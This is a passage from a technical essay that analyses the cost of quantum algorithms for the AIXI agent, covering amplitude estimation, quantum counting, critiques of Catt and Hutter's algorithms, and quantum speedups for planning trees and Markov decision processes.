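A longer observation of an oscillation determines its frequency more precisely. In at least 81% of runs, the error in $\theta$ is at most $\pi/M$. A small error in $\theta$ changes $p$ by about $2\sqrt p$ times as much, which leads to the bound that Brassard and colleagues prove for the estimate $\tilde p$:

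$$|\tilde p-p|\;\le\;\frac{2\pi\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{M}+\frac{\pi^2}{M^2}$$

Each of the $M$ evaluations runs the programs once forwards and once backwards. Repeating the whole procedure nine times and taking the median reduces the risk of a larger error from 19% to below 2%.

In the weather example, six of the 128 seven-bit strings print the record. With $M=16$, amplitude estimation returns about 4.9 out of 128 in 96% of runs. With $M=128$, it returns 6.1 equally often, but a classical computer could by then have run all 128 programs and found the exact answer. The method is useful only when there are many more programs than anyone could run.

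### From probabilities to counts

*Quantum counting* estimates how many programs match by multiplying the estimate by the number of programs $N$. If $s$ programs match, $\sqrt N$ evaluations give an error of at most about $2\pi\sqrt s+11$. For a thousand matches among $2^{60}$ programs, about a billion evaluations would give the count to within 210. A classical computer that ran a billion randomly chosen programs would have about one chance in a million of finding any match.

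The algorithm needs on the order of $\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{N/s}$ evaluations to keep the error below a fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the count. It works even when $s$ is unknown. Brassard and colleagues start with a small $M$ and double it until the estimate is no longer zero, which usually happens when $M$ reaches about $\sqrt{N/s}$. They then run the algorithm once more with an $M$ large enough for the desired accuracy.

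An exact count takes more evaluations, on the order of $\sqrt{(s+1)(N-s+1)}$, or some 34 billion for the thousand matches, ignoring a constant factor. If half of all programs match, the formula gives about $N/2$, so exact quantum counting has no worthwhile advantage over running every program. An approximate total is usually enough for AIXI, as long as the error is small compared with the total.

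### The price of information

With $r$ random programs, the typical error in an estimate of $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/r}$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon p$ shows that sampling needs about $1/(\varepsilon^2p)$ runs when $p$ is small. By the bound above, amplitude estimation needs about $2\pi/(\varepsilon\sqrt p)$ evaluations. Both numbers depend on how probable the history is under the prior, but not directly on the length bound or the number of programs.

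That probability is roughly $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the history. A history is incompressible if no program much shorter than the history can print it. In the running example, each percept has 4 bits, so ten completely unpredictable percepts form an incompressible history of 40 bits, and fifty form one of 200 bits. For an error of 10%, the computation required is as follows.

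| History | Prior probability | Random sampling | Amplitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | $9\times10^{-13}$ | $1.1\times10^{14}$ runs | $7\times10^{7}$ evaluations |
| 200 bits | $6\times10^{-61}$ | $1.6\times10^{62}$ runs | $8\times10^{31}$ evaluations |

Suppose again that a million steps are enough for the whole history and that both machines perform a billion steps a second. Sampling would take about 3,500 years for the 40-bit history, and amplitude estimation about a day and a half. For the 200-bit history, amplitude estimation would take about $5\times10^{21}$ years, which is far too long to be feasible. If the length bound is also 200 bits, a better classical method than sampling is to run every program once, which takes $1.6\times10^{60}$ runs and gives an exact answer. The quantum computer would still be faster by a factor of about $10^{28}$.

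Each additional bit of information in the history doubles the number of samples needed and multiplies the number of evaluations needed for amplitude estimation by $\sqrt2$. Both numbers depend on how much information the history contains, not on its length. If a 30-bit program generates a thousand percepts, the prior probability of that history is at least $2^{-30}$, and two million evaluations are enough for amplitude estimation, although each one has to run the programs through all thousand cycles.

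But real environments usually contain some noise. An environment that produces one truly random bit per cycle doubles the quantum computer's running time every two cycles for as long as the agent runs. A program that reproduces random bits must also contain them, so the length bound has to grow with the history. Under a bound of 60 bits, most histories with much more than 60 bits of information match no program, so the count is zero and the agent can't make a prediction.

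One can also express the quantum computation required in terms of the agent's own predictions. The prior probability $p$ of a history is the product of the probabilities that the agent would have given to each percept just before it arrived. If the agent gives 90% to every percept that occurs, then after a hundred cycles $p\approx2.7\times10^{-5}$, and the computation required has grown by a factor of about 190. A single percept that the agent gave a probability of 1/16 multiplies the computation by four.

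The exponential growth comes from computing the predictions, but the amount of data needed grows much more slowly. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa, 2026) proves that if a $b$-bit program generates a source's description within a time limit, a learner with unlimited computation needs on the order of $b/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ observations to predict the source with error at most $\varepsilon$, except with probability $\delta$. This holds even if the source emits entangled quantum systems. For a 60-bit program and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, that is 60,000 observations, times a constant.

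### Why a prediction is no easier than the totals behind it

Predicting the next bit after an extremely improbable history requires estimating tiny probabilities, even when the prediction itself is a number like 1/2. This is because the probability of a 1 after a history $x$ is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. For a 40-bit incompressible history and an evenly balanced next bit, the ratio is about $4.5\times10^{-13}$ divided by $9\times10^{-13}$.

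If an algorithm estimates both totals with an additive error of up to 0.001, both estimates could be anything between 0 and 0.001, and their ratio would be meaningless. The errors must be small compared with $10^{-12}$. If each total has a relative error of up to 10%, a true probability of 0.5 can come out anywhere between 0.41 and 0.61. Estimating both totals to within 10% takes about 160 million evaluations.

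The computer could instead start by using amplitude amplification to prepare a superposition of only the programs that fit the history, and then use amplitude estimation to find the fraction of them that continue with 1. That fraction is not tiny, so 66 evaluations are enough to estimate it to within 0.05. However, each evaluation has to prepare the superposition and then undo the preparation, and each of those steps takes about 820,000 rounds. The total is about 110 million rounds, so the factor of $1/\sqrt p$ has only moved from the estimation to the preparation.

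For a rough prediction, amplitude estimation has no advantage over simply repeating Grover's search. A hundred searches give a typical error of 0.05 and take about 82 million rounds. Amplitude estimation takes fewer rounds when the agent needs more accuracy. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes about a billion rounds with amplitude estimation and 8.2 billion with repeated searches. AIXI would need this kind of accuracy whenever two actions have nearly equal values or an unlikely outcome carries a very large reward or penalty.

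The same factor appears in work on more limited agents. *Quantum Bayesian Networks Can Speed up Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Cunha, Ramôa and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that cannot see the state of its environment directly. The agent models the environment as a Bayesian network, a graph of which variables directly influence which others. A classical agent updates its beliefs by simulating the network many times and discarding every simulation that does not match what it observed. Amplitude amplification reduces the number of simulations from about $1/p$ to about $1/\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the probability of the observation.

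Cunha and colleagues also count the operations needed by the circuit that runs the network, which many analyses treat as a black box. With those operations included, they find a speedup for sparse networks, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, but none when a variable can depend on many others or when the agent sees the full state of its environment. They note that $p$ typically shrinks exponentially with the number of variables. Their agent has one advantage over AIXI because it tracks a fixed set of hidden states and updates its beliefs one observation at a time. A quantum version of AIXI that starts afresh in every cycle has to condition on its entire history each time.

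### Catt and Hutter's three algorithms

Catt and Hutter propose three quantum algorithms for their shortened speed prior. These would replace their classical algorithm, which counts the matching $n$-bit programs in each of $n^2$ phases. In the table, $k$ determines how reliable the result is, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

| Algorithm | Stated running time | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
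| Classical count | $n^4\,2^n$ | The speed prior, exactly |
| Quantum counting | $n^4\,2^{n/2}$ | The speed prior, approximately |
| Repeated Deutsch–Jozsa | $k\,n^4/\varepsilon^2$ | The speed prior, with additive error $\varepsilon$ |
| Quasi-conditional prior | $k\,n^4/\varepsilon^2$ | A different quantity, with additive error $\varepsilon$ |

The factor $n^4$ in all four running times wrongly assumes that a program runs for about $i$ steps in phase $i$. Under Schmidhuber's definition, which Catt and Hutter adopt, an $n$-bit program gets $2^{i-n}$ steps in phase $i$. For $n=10$, each program would get $2^{90}$ steps in the last of the hundred phases. Stopping after about $n+2\log_2n$ phases would limit each program to roughly $n^2$ steps. The comparison between $2^n$ and $2^{n/2}$ is unaffected, since the classical and quantum algorithms run programs for the same number of steps.

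#### Quantum counting

The first quantum algorithm replaces the count in each phase with quantum counting, which uses about $2^{n/2}$ evaluations and gives an approximate result. Catt and Hutter state its accuracy in terms of the angle $\theta$, which makes the possible error in the count hard to see. By the bound of Brassard and colleagues, the estimate is within about 0.6% of the true count if a million programs match, and within 21% if a thousand do. If only ten match, the error can be as large as 31, so the estimate may be useless.

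When only a handful of programs match, the computer can count them exactly in a number of steps still proportional to $2^{n/2}$, but with a larger constant. When many match, an exact count takes more steps than that, but an approximate count is accurate enough. The quadratic speedup therefore holds if the user accepts a small relative error in the second case. Catt and Hutter doubt that an exponential speedup is possible, partly because they conjecture that computing this prior is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems.

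#### The exponential speedup

The second algorithm has no factor of $2^n$ or $2^{n/2}$ in its stated running time. It uses the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm without the usual guarantee that the function is constant or balanced. If a fraction $p$ of the programs match, the final measurement returns all zeros with probability $(1-2p)^2$. The computer repeats the procedure, records how often this happens, and solves for $p$. Fractions $p$ and $1-p$ give the same probability, but for a long history the smaller one is clearly correct.

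Catt and Hutter use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, to show that $k/\varepsilon^2$ repetitions are enough for an additive error of at most $\varepsilon$, with a failure probability of at most $2e^{-2k}$. The same bound holds for a classical computer that runs $k/\varepsilon^2$ randomly chosen programs and records the fraction that match. The exponential speedup therefore comes from allowing an additive error, and a classical computer gets the same speedup when that error is allowed.

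When $p$ is small, the quantum procedure needs about half as many program runs as testing randomly chosen programs to reach the same accuracy, a small advantage that does not grow with $n$. A quantum trial gives a result other than all zeros with probability about $4p$, while a randomly chosen program matches with probability $p$. The quantum computer therefore needs about a quarter as many trials, but each trial runs the programs twice, once forwards and once backwards.

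A bound on additive error is also a very weak requirement here. For a 40-bit incompressible string, the true value is around $10^{-12}$, so an algorithm that always answers 0 has an additive error far below 0.001.

Catt and Hutter acknowledge that the quantity may be as small as $2^{-n}$, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be at most $2^{-n}$ as well. The running time then becomes $k\,n^4\,2^{2n}$, which is worse than the classical $n^4\,2^n$. Their example is predicting the next bit after a random sequence. The factor $2^{2n}$ is somewhat too pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality ignores how little the average varies when matches are rare. If $p$ is about $2^{-n}$, a bound that accounts for this requires about $2^n/\varepsilon^2$ trials for a relative error of $\varepsilon$. But a classical computer can still do better by running each of the $2^n$ programs once.

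The error analysis also confuses the fraction of matching programs with their number, which is $2^n$ times larger. The original lemma bounds the error in the fraction, but Catt and Hutter restate it as a bound on the error in the number when they apply it to the speed prior. Estimating the number to within $\varepsilon$ would take $2^{2n}$ times as many trials. Their algorithm then multiplies the estimate by $2^{-n}$, as if it were the number, although it is already the fraction. Removing this factor repairs the algorithm, and the stated running time is then correct for an additive error of $\varepsilon$ in the speed prior. The repair does not affect the comparison with random sampling.

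#### The quasi-conditional prior

The third algorithm tries to avoid tiny probabilities by giving the programs the history as input. To predict whether a string $x$ will follow a history $y$, it counts the programs $p$ for which the machine, given $p$ followed by $y$, prints $y$ and then $x$. The programs can copy $y$ from the input instead of encoding it themselves. The fraction that match can therefore stay reasonably large even when $y$ is long and random, and the repeated Deutsch–Jozsa procedure can estimate that fraction quickly.

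Catt and Hutter only conjecture that this quasi-conditional prior is close enough to the real conditional one. They also say they have not ruled out histories for which the required $\varepsilon$ is still extremely small.

One reason to doubt the conjecture is that Solomonoff's method learns only by dropping programs that fail to generate the history. If programs receive the history as input, "copy the input, then print 0" and "copy the input, then print 1" both remain in the count after any history, even a thousand 1s. A program can find a pattern in the history and continue it, but it gets the same weight whether or not the rule it uses would have predicted the earlier bits correctly.

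The definition also ties program length to the length of the continuation $x$. Taken literally, it would limit a forecast of a single bit to programs one bit long. A longer continuation allows longer programs, but the prior still doesn't depend on whether they fit the past.

Even if the conjecture were true, the speedup would not require a quantum computer. Random sampling can estimate the quasi-conditional prior with the same additive error in about the same number of trials. Catt and Hutter call their algorithm exponentially faster than classical methods because they compare it with a classical algorithm for the original conditional prior. Their agent AIXIq uses the quasi-conditional prior, so it has both problems.

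### Keeping beliefs from one cycle to the next

Like the quantum version of AIXItl, all these methods reprocess the whole history in every cycle. An agent that kept its beliefs as a quantum state might avoid this. At the end of a cycle, its memory would hold a superposition of all programs that fit the history so far, and to process the next percept, it would only need to run them for one more cycle.

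*Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) describes an agent with this kind of memory. In the ideal case, the agent's internal state could represent the entire universal mixture. When a percept arrives, the update keeps the part of the mixture that agrees with it, then divides by the probability the mixture had given to that percept. Mathematically, the division just makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

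On a quantum computer, the agent would have to make this update to its stored state by measurement. It runs the stored programs for one more cycle and measures whether their output agrees with the real percept. The measurement finds agreement with exactly the probability that the agent had given to that percept. If it does, the memory holds the correct updated state, and the update has taken almost no computation. Otherwise, the memory holds only programs that contradict what the agent has just observed, and the agent has to rebuild the correct state from the beginning.

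If ten unpredictable percepts each have probability 1/16, the state survives all ten updates with probability $16^{-10}=2^{-40}$. This equals the prior probability of the history, so the agent is no more likely to succeed than if it had picked one random program at the start. Keeping many copies of the state does not solve the problem, because the agent would need about $2^{40}$ copies for one to be likely to survive.

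Amplitude amplification could raise the probability of a successful update, but each round has to undo and repeat the procedure that prepared the state. A stored state does not include a way to do this, so the agent would have to go back to the original superposition of all programs and condition on the whole history again, which takes the usual $1/\sqrt p$ or so rounds. It can always do this because its history is an ordinary classical record. Hiroka and colleagues point out that reading such a record does not alter it, while measuring a quantum system can disturb it.

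The agent also has to consult its beliefs before it acts. Measuring which percept comes next gives a single sample and leaves only the programs that predict that percept, so if a different one arrives, the state is lost. An accurate estimate requires preparing the state and reversing the preparation many times, and the stored state again doesn't help. A quantum memory would last longest in an environment the agent already predicts almost perfectly. If the agent assigns 99% probability to each percept that occurs, and does nothing else with the state, it has to rebuild the state about once every hundred cycles.

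A classical agent avoids these difficulties because it can write down the programs that fit. In the running example, about a million of the $2^{60}$ strings fit a history with 40 bits of information. If each also needs 1,000 bits of working memory, the list takes up about 140 megabytes. The agent then runs those million programs for one more cycle and deletes the ones that are wrong. A quantum agent that starts again needs about a hundred million rounds for a rough prediction, and each round covers the whole history. But the classical agent has to run all $2^{60}$ programs to make the list in the first place.

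Combining the two would work better than either alone. A quantum computer could use Grover's algorithm to find the programs that fit, and a classical computer could store them and update the list. Finding all million programs would take about 1.7 trillion rounds, or roughly a century at a billion steps a second, assuming there is enough quantum memory to cross off each match. Without that memory, the search takes longer because it keeps finding the same programs.

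The agent could also settle for a sample of programs. A thousand searches would take about 19 days and give predictions with a typical error of up to 0.016. The classical computer could then update this sample much faster. But each completely unpredictable percept eliminates about fifteen in sixteen of the stored programs, leaving about sixty after one such percept, four after two, and probably none after three. The agent would then have to search again, and each search would take 64 times as many rounds because the history would contain 12 more bits of information.

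## Planning ahead: quantum algorithms for the expectimax tree

To choose an action from its predictions, AIXI works backwards through the tree of possible futures, which has $2^{60}$ leaves in the running example. For each future cycle, it averages over the possible percepts and then takes the best action. Quantum algorithms can speed up either operation on its own, but AIXI alternates between them ten times.

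To analyze the tree separately from the programs, suppose for now that a subroutine supplies the probability of each percept, given the history and the next action. A query returns the total reward at one leaf, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

### Games against an opponent

The best-understood game trees are those without chance. Suppose two players take turns, and each leaf is a win (1) or a loss (0) for the first player. When the first player moves, one winning move is enough, so the position's value is the logical OR of the values below it. When the opponent moves, the first player is sure of winning only if every move leads to a win for the first player, so the value is the logical AND.

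A classical program can skip many leaves, because it can stop examining a position once it has found one winning move. If every position offers two moves and the program tries them in random order, it reads about $N^{0.753}$ of the $N$ leaves, and no classical method does better. For $2^{60}$ leaves, that is about $4\times10^{13}$ instead of $10^{18}$.

Grover search computes the OR of $n$ values with about $\sqrt n$ queries, and it computes an AND by looking for a 0. One search can use another as its subroutine, so a computer can nest them all the way down the tree. *Every NAND formula of size N can be evaluated in time* $N^{1/2+o(1)}$, a preprint by Ambainis, Childs and colleagues, gives the number of queries for a regular tree of depth $d$ as $\sqrt N\cdot O(\log N)^{d-1}$. The logarithms arise because a search works only if its subroutine is almost always right, so each level has to repeat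 the level below. This overhead is small for a shallow tree with many moves per position. With two moves per position, each level saves a factor of only $\sqrt2$, which is less than the overhead.

Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann (2007), in *A Quantum Algorithm for the Hamiltonian NAND Tree*, found a method without nested searches. They rewrite the game as a tree of NAND operations, each of which gives 0 only if both of its inputs are 1. A quantum particle travels along a line of sites with the tree attached at the middle. A wave with exactly zero energy passes the tree if the root's value is 1 and bounces back if it is 0, so measuring which side the particle ends up on gives the root's value.

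A wave of exactly zero energy would be infinitely long. A finite wave contains a small range of energies, and the method works if the tree affects them all alike. The tree's sensitivity to energy roughly doubles every two levels, so for $N$ leaves the wave must be about $\sqrt N$ long, and the running time is proportional to its length. Farhi and colleagues prove that this running time is the best possible. A NAND tree with $N$ leaves can determine whether the number of 1s among $\sqrt N$ bits is odd or even, and any quantum algorithm needs on the order of $\sqrt N$ steps for that.

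The leaves act on their computer continuously, like a physical force, so it does not make separate queries. *Discrete-query quantum algorithm for NAND trees*, by Childs, Cleve and colleagues, showed that a computer making ordinary queries can do nearly as well. Ambainis, Childs and colleagues extended the result to every formula built from AND and OR, however unbalanced, with $N^{1/2+o(1)}$ steps, where $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. According to *The quantum query complexity of read-many formulas* (2011), later work reduced the number of queries to the order of $\sqrt N$, which matches the lower bound.

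In most games the leaves have scores rather than just wins and losses. Cleve, Gavinsky and Yonge-Mallo (2007), in *Quantum Algorithms for Evaluating MIN-MAX Trees*, reduce this case to the win-loss case. Their algorithm picks a random leaf and checks whether the value of the whole tree is below that leaf's score. It does this by replacing each leaf with a 1 if its score reaches that threshold and a 0 otherwise, then evaluating the resulting AND-OR tree. It then picks another random leaf with a score in the remaining range and repeats the check. After a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$, it has probably found the exact value.

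If an opponent chose AIXI's percepts to minimise its reward, a quantum computer could therefore evaluate the tree in the running example with about $2^{30}$ queries, times a logarithmic factor.

### Why averages are harder

AIXI's tree has averages where a game tree has the opponent's moves. Testing whether each value is above a threshold does not show whether their average is, so the computer needs the size of each value. Suppose three equally likely percepts lead to values of 0.4, 0.4 and 1. Only one of them is above 0.5, but their average is 0.6. With values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, again only the third is above 0.5, but the average is about 0.27.

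Skipping branches is also harder in an expectimax tree than in an ordinary game tree. In a game, one good reply by the opponent is enough to reject a move, but a bad percept may be too unlikely to matter. Raat, Incerti-Medici and colleagues (2026), in *How fast can a parent estimate the value of their children?*, study trees that mix players' moves with chance. They know of no way to skip branches that would reduce the number of samples needed to approximate such a tree's value.

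Quantum algorithms offer no shortcut to an exact average either, because exact quantum counting can take about as many queries as there are values. The agent can add up the values for all percepts, or use amplitude estimation and accept some error.

### Errors and constants over ten cycles

Let $T_j$ be the number of leaf queries needed to evaluate a position with $j$ cycles to go. Suppose that finding the best of $|A|$ actions takes $c\sqrt{|A|}$ evaluations, for some constant $c$. If the agent adds up all $|E|$ percepts, then

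$$T_j=c\sqrt{|A|}\;|E|\;T_{j-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T_m=\big(c\sqrt{|A|}\;|E|\big)^m$$

If the agent instead estimates each average with an error of at most $\delta$, it uses the next level about $c'/\delta$ times, where $c'$ is another constant. The factor $|E|$ becomes $c'/\delta$.

Taking a maximum does not increase the error. If every action's value is off by at most 0.03, so is the highest of them. An average passes on the errors of the values below it and adds its own $\delta$. After $m$ cycles the error can be as large as $m\delta$, so a total error of $\varepsilon$ requires $\delta=\varepsilon/m$, and the cost is

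$$T_m=\Big(\frac{c\,c'\,m\sqrt{|A|}}{\varepsilon}\Big)^m$$

In the running example, a total error of 0.1 allows an error of 0.01 per cycle. Each estimate would then evaluate the next level about 100 times, even if $c'$ were only 1, but the agent can compute the average exactly with 16 evaluations. Combining the two algorithms directly therefore speeds up only the maximum, which reduces the number of queries from $(4\cdot16)^{10}=2^{60}$ to $(2\cdot16)^{10}=2^{50}$, ignoring constant factors.

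The constant factors are enough to cancel this gain when the agent has few actions. With four actions, the square root saves a factor of 2 per cycle, so $c$ must be less than 2 for any saving to remain. But every Grover round runs its subroutine twice, which multiplies the total by $2^{10}$ over ten cycles. Finding a maximum also takes several searches. Dürr and Høyer's upper bound is about 51 steps for four candidates, so the agent should simply evaluate all four. With two runs per step, their bound guarantees a saving only when there are more than about 2,700 actions, though the real threshold may be lower. With a million actions, the guaranteed saving is a factor of about 20 per cycle, or about $10^{13}$ over ten cycles, but the agent then has $10^{60}$ action sequences to consider.

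### Many possible percepts

Estimation is more useful when the agent can receive many different percepts, because the work needed for an exact average grows with the number of percepts, while the work needed for an estimate depends only on the error allowed. The computer estimates an average by rotating an extra qubit so that the probability of reading 1 equals the value of the branch. About 320 evaluations give an error of at most 0.01, according to the bound of Brassard and colleagues, and each evaluation runs the next level twice.

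A classical agent can also avoid looking at every percept. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proposed *sparse sampling*, in which a planner draws a fixed number of random outcomes for each action at each point in the tree and averages over them. Averaging 2,500 samples of a value between 0 and 1 gives a typical error of at most 0.01. The table compares the methods, all of which evaluate every action, for four actions and ten cycles.

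| Method | Runs of the next level per action | Leaf queries in total |
|---|---|---|
| Add up 16 percepts | 16 | $10^{18}$ |
| Add up 65,536 percepts | 65,536 | $10^{54}$ |
| Sparse sampling | 2,500 | $10^{40}$ |
| Amplitude estimation | 640 | $10^{34}$ |

With 16-bit percepts, both estimates take far less computation than the exact average, and the quantum one appears to take a million times less than the classical one. But the amplitude estimation figure leaves out the repetitions needed to make it reliable. A single estimate misses its error bound up to 19% of the time. Each level uses the level below hundreds of times, so failures must be much rarer than that, which takes dozens of repetitions. Thirty repetitions per level multiply the total by about $6\times10^{14}$, and sparse sampling then takes less computation.

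Amplitude estimation becomes more efficient than sparse sampling again when the agent needs more accuracy. With thirty repetitions, the two methods are equally efficient at an error of roughly 0.0013 per cycle. At that error, sparse sampling needs about 140,000 samples per action at every level, so neither method could plan ten cycles ahead in practice.

### A better way to nest estimates

Much of this cost comes from making every sample equally accurate. Sun, Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Optimal Quantum Speedups for Repeatedly Nested Expectation Estimation*, describe a method that avoids this. They study averages of functions of further averages, which arise in problems such as an investor deciding each day whether to sell or wait.

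Their method first estimates the average from rough values of the branches, which take little computation. It then corrects this estimate by adding the average difference between the rough values and slightly more accurate ones, then the average difference between those and still more accurate ones, and so on. More accurate values take more computation, but they also differ less from one stage to the next, so a few samples are enough to estimate the difference. These two effects balance, so every stage takes about the same amount of computation.

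For a fixed number of nested averages, a classical computer can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in this way with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. It chooses at random how far to refine each sample, so it seldom performs the longest computations. Sun and colleagues show that a direct quantum translation fails because a superposition takes as long as its slowest branch. For ten nested averages, the translation needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^{10}$ steps. With an error of 0.1, that is $10^{10}$, compared with 100 for the classical method, ignoring constants.

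They solve this by replacing the random choice with a fixed schedule, which reduces the amount of quantum computation to about $1/\varepsilon$. This bound also contains $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ raised to a power that grows by three with each additional average. For ten averages the power is 28, so at an error of 0.01 the logarithms could multiply the amount of computation by about $4\times10^{18}$, while the quadratic speedup divides it by 100.

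Selling or waiting is a choice between a known amount and one uncertain value, but AIXI has to compare several uncertain values. Raat and colleagues extend the method to trees that require such comparisons. Taking the maximum of several estimates tends to select overestimates. Suppose the estimate for each of four equally good actions is right three times out of four and too high by 0.2 otherwise. The typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate is 0.1, but the highest of the four is too high 68% of the time, and its typical error is 0.17. Raat and colleagues prevent this by taking the median of repeated estimates for each action before comparing the actions. They also replace Dürr and Høyer's algorithm, which makes measurements along the way and therefore cannot run inside another quantum algorithm.

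For a tree in which $m$ choices alternate with $m$ averages, and every position has $b$ branches, they compare

$$\text{quantum: }\;\frac{b^{m/2}}{\varepsilon}\qquad\qquad\text{classical: }\;\frac{b^m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

This approach keeps both speedups, which a direct combination could not do. With $b=4$ actions, $m=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give about 10,000 and 100 million. They don't depend on the number of percepts, because both methods sample percepts.

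These formulas treat the depth as a constant and omit the factors that depend on it. The full quantum bound includes a factor of $D^{4D}$, where $D=2m$ is the number of levels, a logarithm to the power $4D$, and an unspecified constant to the power $D$. For ten cycles, $D^{4D}=20^{80}\approx10^{104}$. The true figure may be much lower, because such bounds are often loose, and the classical method also has depth-dependent factors. Raat and colleagues claim the speedup in the number of branches only for trees that are wide compared with their depth. An agent that plans one or two cycles ahead with thousands of possible actions might benefit, but nothing yet shows that AIXI would benefit over a long horizon.

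### When the agent can see the state

Planning takes far less work if the agent can learn everything relevant about the future from the current state. Such a problem is called a Markov decision process. In chess, for example, the best move depends on the position and hardly at all on how the players reached it. A planner can compute one value per state and time step, working backward from the last step, and reuse it for every history that leads to that state at that step.

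*Quantum Algorithms for Finite-horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops quantum versions of this method. In the table, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the horizon and $\varepsilon$ the permitted error in the total reward, which can be as large as $H$. The entries leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Task | Classical | Quantum |
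|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy, known probabilities | $S^2AH$ | $S^2\sqrt A\,H$ |
| Nearly optimal policy, known probabilities | $S^2AH$ | $S^{1.5}\sqrt A\,H^3/\varepsilon$ |
| Nearly optimal policy, from samples | $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $S\sqrt A\,H^3/\varepsilon$ |
| Lower bound on the number of samples | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $S\sqrt A\,H^{1.5}/\varepsilon$ |

The classical method for known probabilities goes through every action in every state at every time step and sums over all possible next states, which takes $S\cdot A\cdot H\cdot S$ operations. Quantum maximum finding replaces $A$ with $\sqrt A$. Estimating the sum over next states also divides the total by $\sqrt S$, but multiplies it by $H^2/\varepsilon$.

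With four actions, ten time steps and an error of 1, the second saving outweighs the extra queries it requires only if there are more than about 10,000 states. For a thousand states, the exact classical method takes 40 million queries, the exact quantum method 20 million and the approximate quantum method 63 million. For a million states, the approximate quantum method takes $2\times10^{12}$ queries, a twentieth as many as the classical method.

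AIXI cannot use this shortcut, because its predictions depend on which programs fit the entire history. Two histories that end with the same percept can leave different programs in the sum, so the best action can differ. Each history is therefore a separate state, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. In the running example, there are $64^9=2^{54}$ possible histories by the start of the tenth cycle.

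The algorithms of Luo and colleagues compute and store the values one state at a time. Applied to these histories, they would use the quantum maximum once for each history instead of nesting it through the tree, so they would only halve the total number of queries, from $2^{60}$ to $2^{59}$. The agent would also have to store $2^{54}$ values.

The lower bound in the last row is proportional to the number of states, so no quantum algorithm can avoid that factor when it has to produce a good policy for every state. This bound does not determine how hard AIXI's task is, because AIXI needs only the best action for its actual history.

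### When the agent can only infer the state

The agents that Cunha and colleagues study fall between these cases. They know what states the world can be in and how it changes, but have to infer its current state from their observations. Their planner builds the same kind of tree as AIXI, but each node has a probability distribution over hidden states instead of a mixture of programs.

A quantum computer helps only with the belief updates, where amplitude amplification reduces the number of discarded simulations. To predict rewards and observations, the planner sets the current state and action and simulates what follows. It can use every one of these simulations, and a quantum version of this step would be slower. An agent that sees the full state has no beliefs to update, so it gains nothing from a quantum computer.

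Let $S$, $A$, $\Omega$ and $R$ be the numbers of states, actions, observations and reward values, $H$ the horizon, $N$ the number of variables in the model, $M$ the largest number of other variables that any variable directly depends on, and $n$ the number of samples used to estimate a reward. Cunha and colleagues give the order of the classical cost as

$$n\,N\,M\,(A\,\Omega)^{H-1}\Big(A+\big((R+\Omega)\,S^{H-1}\big)^2\,c_l\Big),\qquad c_l=\sum_p\frac1p$$

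The sum runs over the probabilities $p$ of all observations in the tree. The quantum version replaces $c_l$ with $q_l=\sum_p 1/\sqrt p$. Both versions have the factor $(A\,\Omega)^{H-1}$, which comes from the size of the tree, so a quantum computer does each belief update with less computation but does not reduce the number of updates.

If belief updates account for most of the computation, the speedup is $c_l/q_l$. Cunha and colleagues show that $c_l$ lies between $q_l$ and $q_l^2$, so the speedup ranges from none to quadratic. When all 16 percepts in the running example are equally likely, the ratio is 4.

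The quantum formula assumes that $2^M$ is about as small as $M$. Without that assumption, the quantum updates need $2^M/M$ times as much computation, because the circuit needs a separate rotation for every combination of values that a variable depends on. This factor is 2 for $M=1$ or 2, about 2.7 for $M=3$, and about 100 for $M=10$. In a densely connected model, the factor is much larger than any likely gain.

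Cunha and colleagues simulated their planner on two small problems. In the first, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure (a reward of 5) and the other a tiger (a penalty of 10). It can open a door or, for a penalty of 1, listen for the tiger, with a 15% chance of hearing it behind the wrong door. In the second, a robot looks for a treasure room among four rooms arranged in a circle. It chooses between two levers, one of which works more often but does more damage when it fails.

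Both planners looked two steps ahead and used the same number of simulations, including discarded ones. The table shows the average reward collected over 50 time steps.

| Problem | Classical samples per estimate | $c_l/q_l$ | Classical reward | Quantum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5 | 1.5 | −31 | −4 |
| Robot | 50 | 2.7 | 66 | 69 |

The quantum agent does better because it discards fewer simulations, which leaves it more usable samples. The difference is larger in the tiger problem because five samples are too few for good decisions there, so a few more help a great deal. Cunha and colleagues chose the sample counts that showed the largest difference, and rewards varied widely between runs. They report improvements of 94% and 8% in the text, but these do not match the totals in their table.

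The experiments count one use of the quantum circuit as equal to one classical simulation. Including the factor $2^M/M$, which is at least 2, outweighs the ratio of 1.5 in the tiger problem. In the robot problem, the four rooms and four actions take two bits each, so the next room depends on at least four binary variables. This makes the factor at least 4, which is more than the ratio of 2.7. The comparison is rough because both formulas omit constants, but it suggests that neither problem would run faster on a real quantum computer.

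The tiger problem also shows why an agent cannot avoid the tree by searching for the best fixed sequence of actions. Grover's algorithm suits that search. With four actions and ten cycles there are about a million sequences, and Dürr and Høyer's limit for searching them is about 24,000 steps. But an agent that commits to its actions in advance cannot respond to what it hears. Opening a door at random has an expected reward of −2.5, so the best fixed plan for two steps is to listen twice, which totals −2. An agent that listens once and then opens the door that seems safe can expect $-1+0.85\cdot5-0.15\cdot10=1.75$.

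### AIXIq

Catt and Hutter's agent AIXIq keeps AIXI's full tree. It follows the same formula as their classical agent AIXI-Spd, but gets the weight of each future from a quantum estimate of the quasi-conditional prior. Their stated costs are

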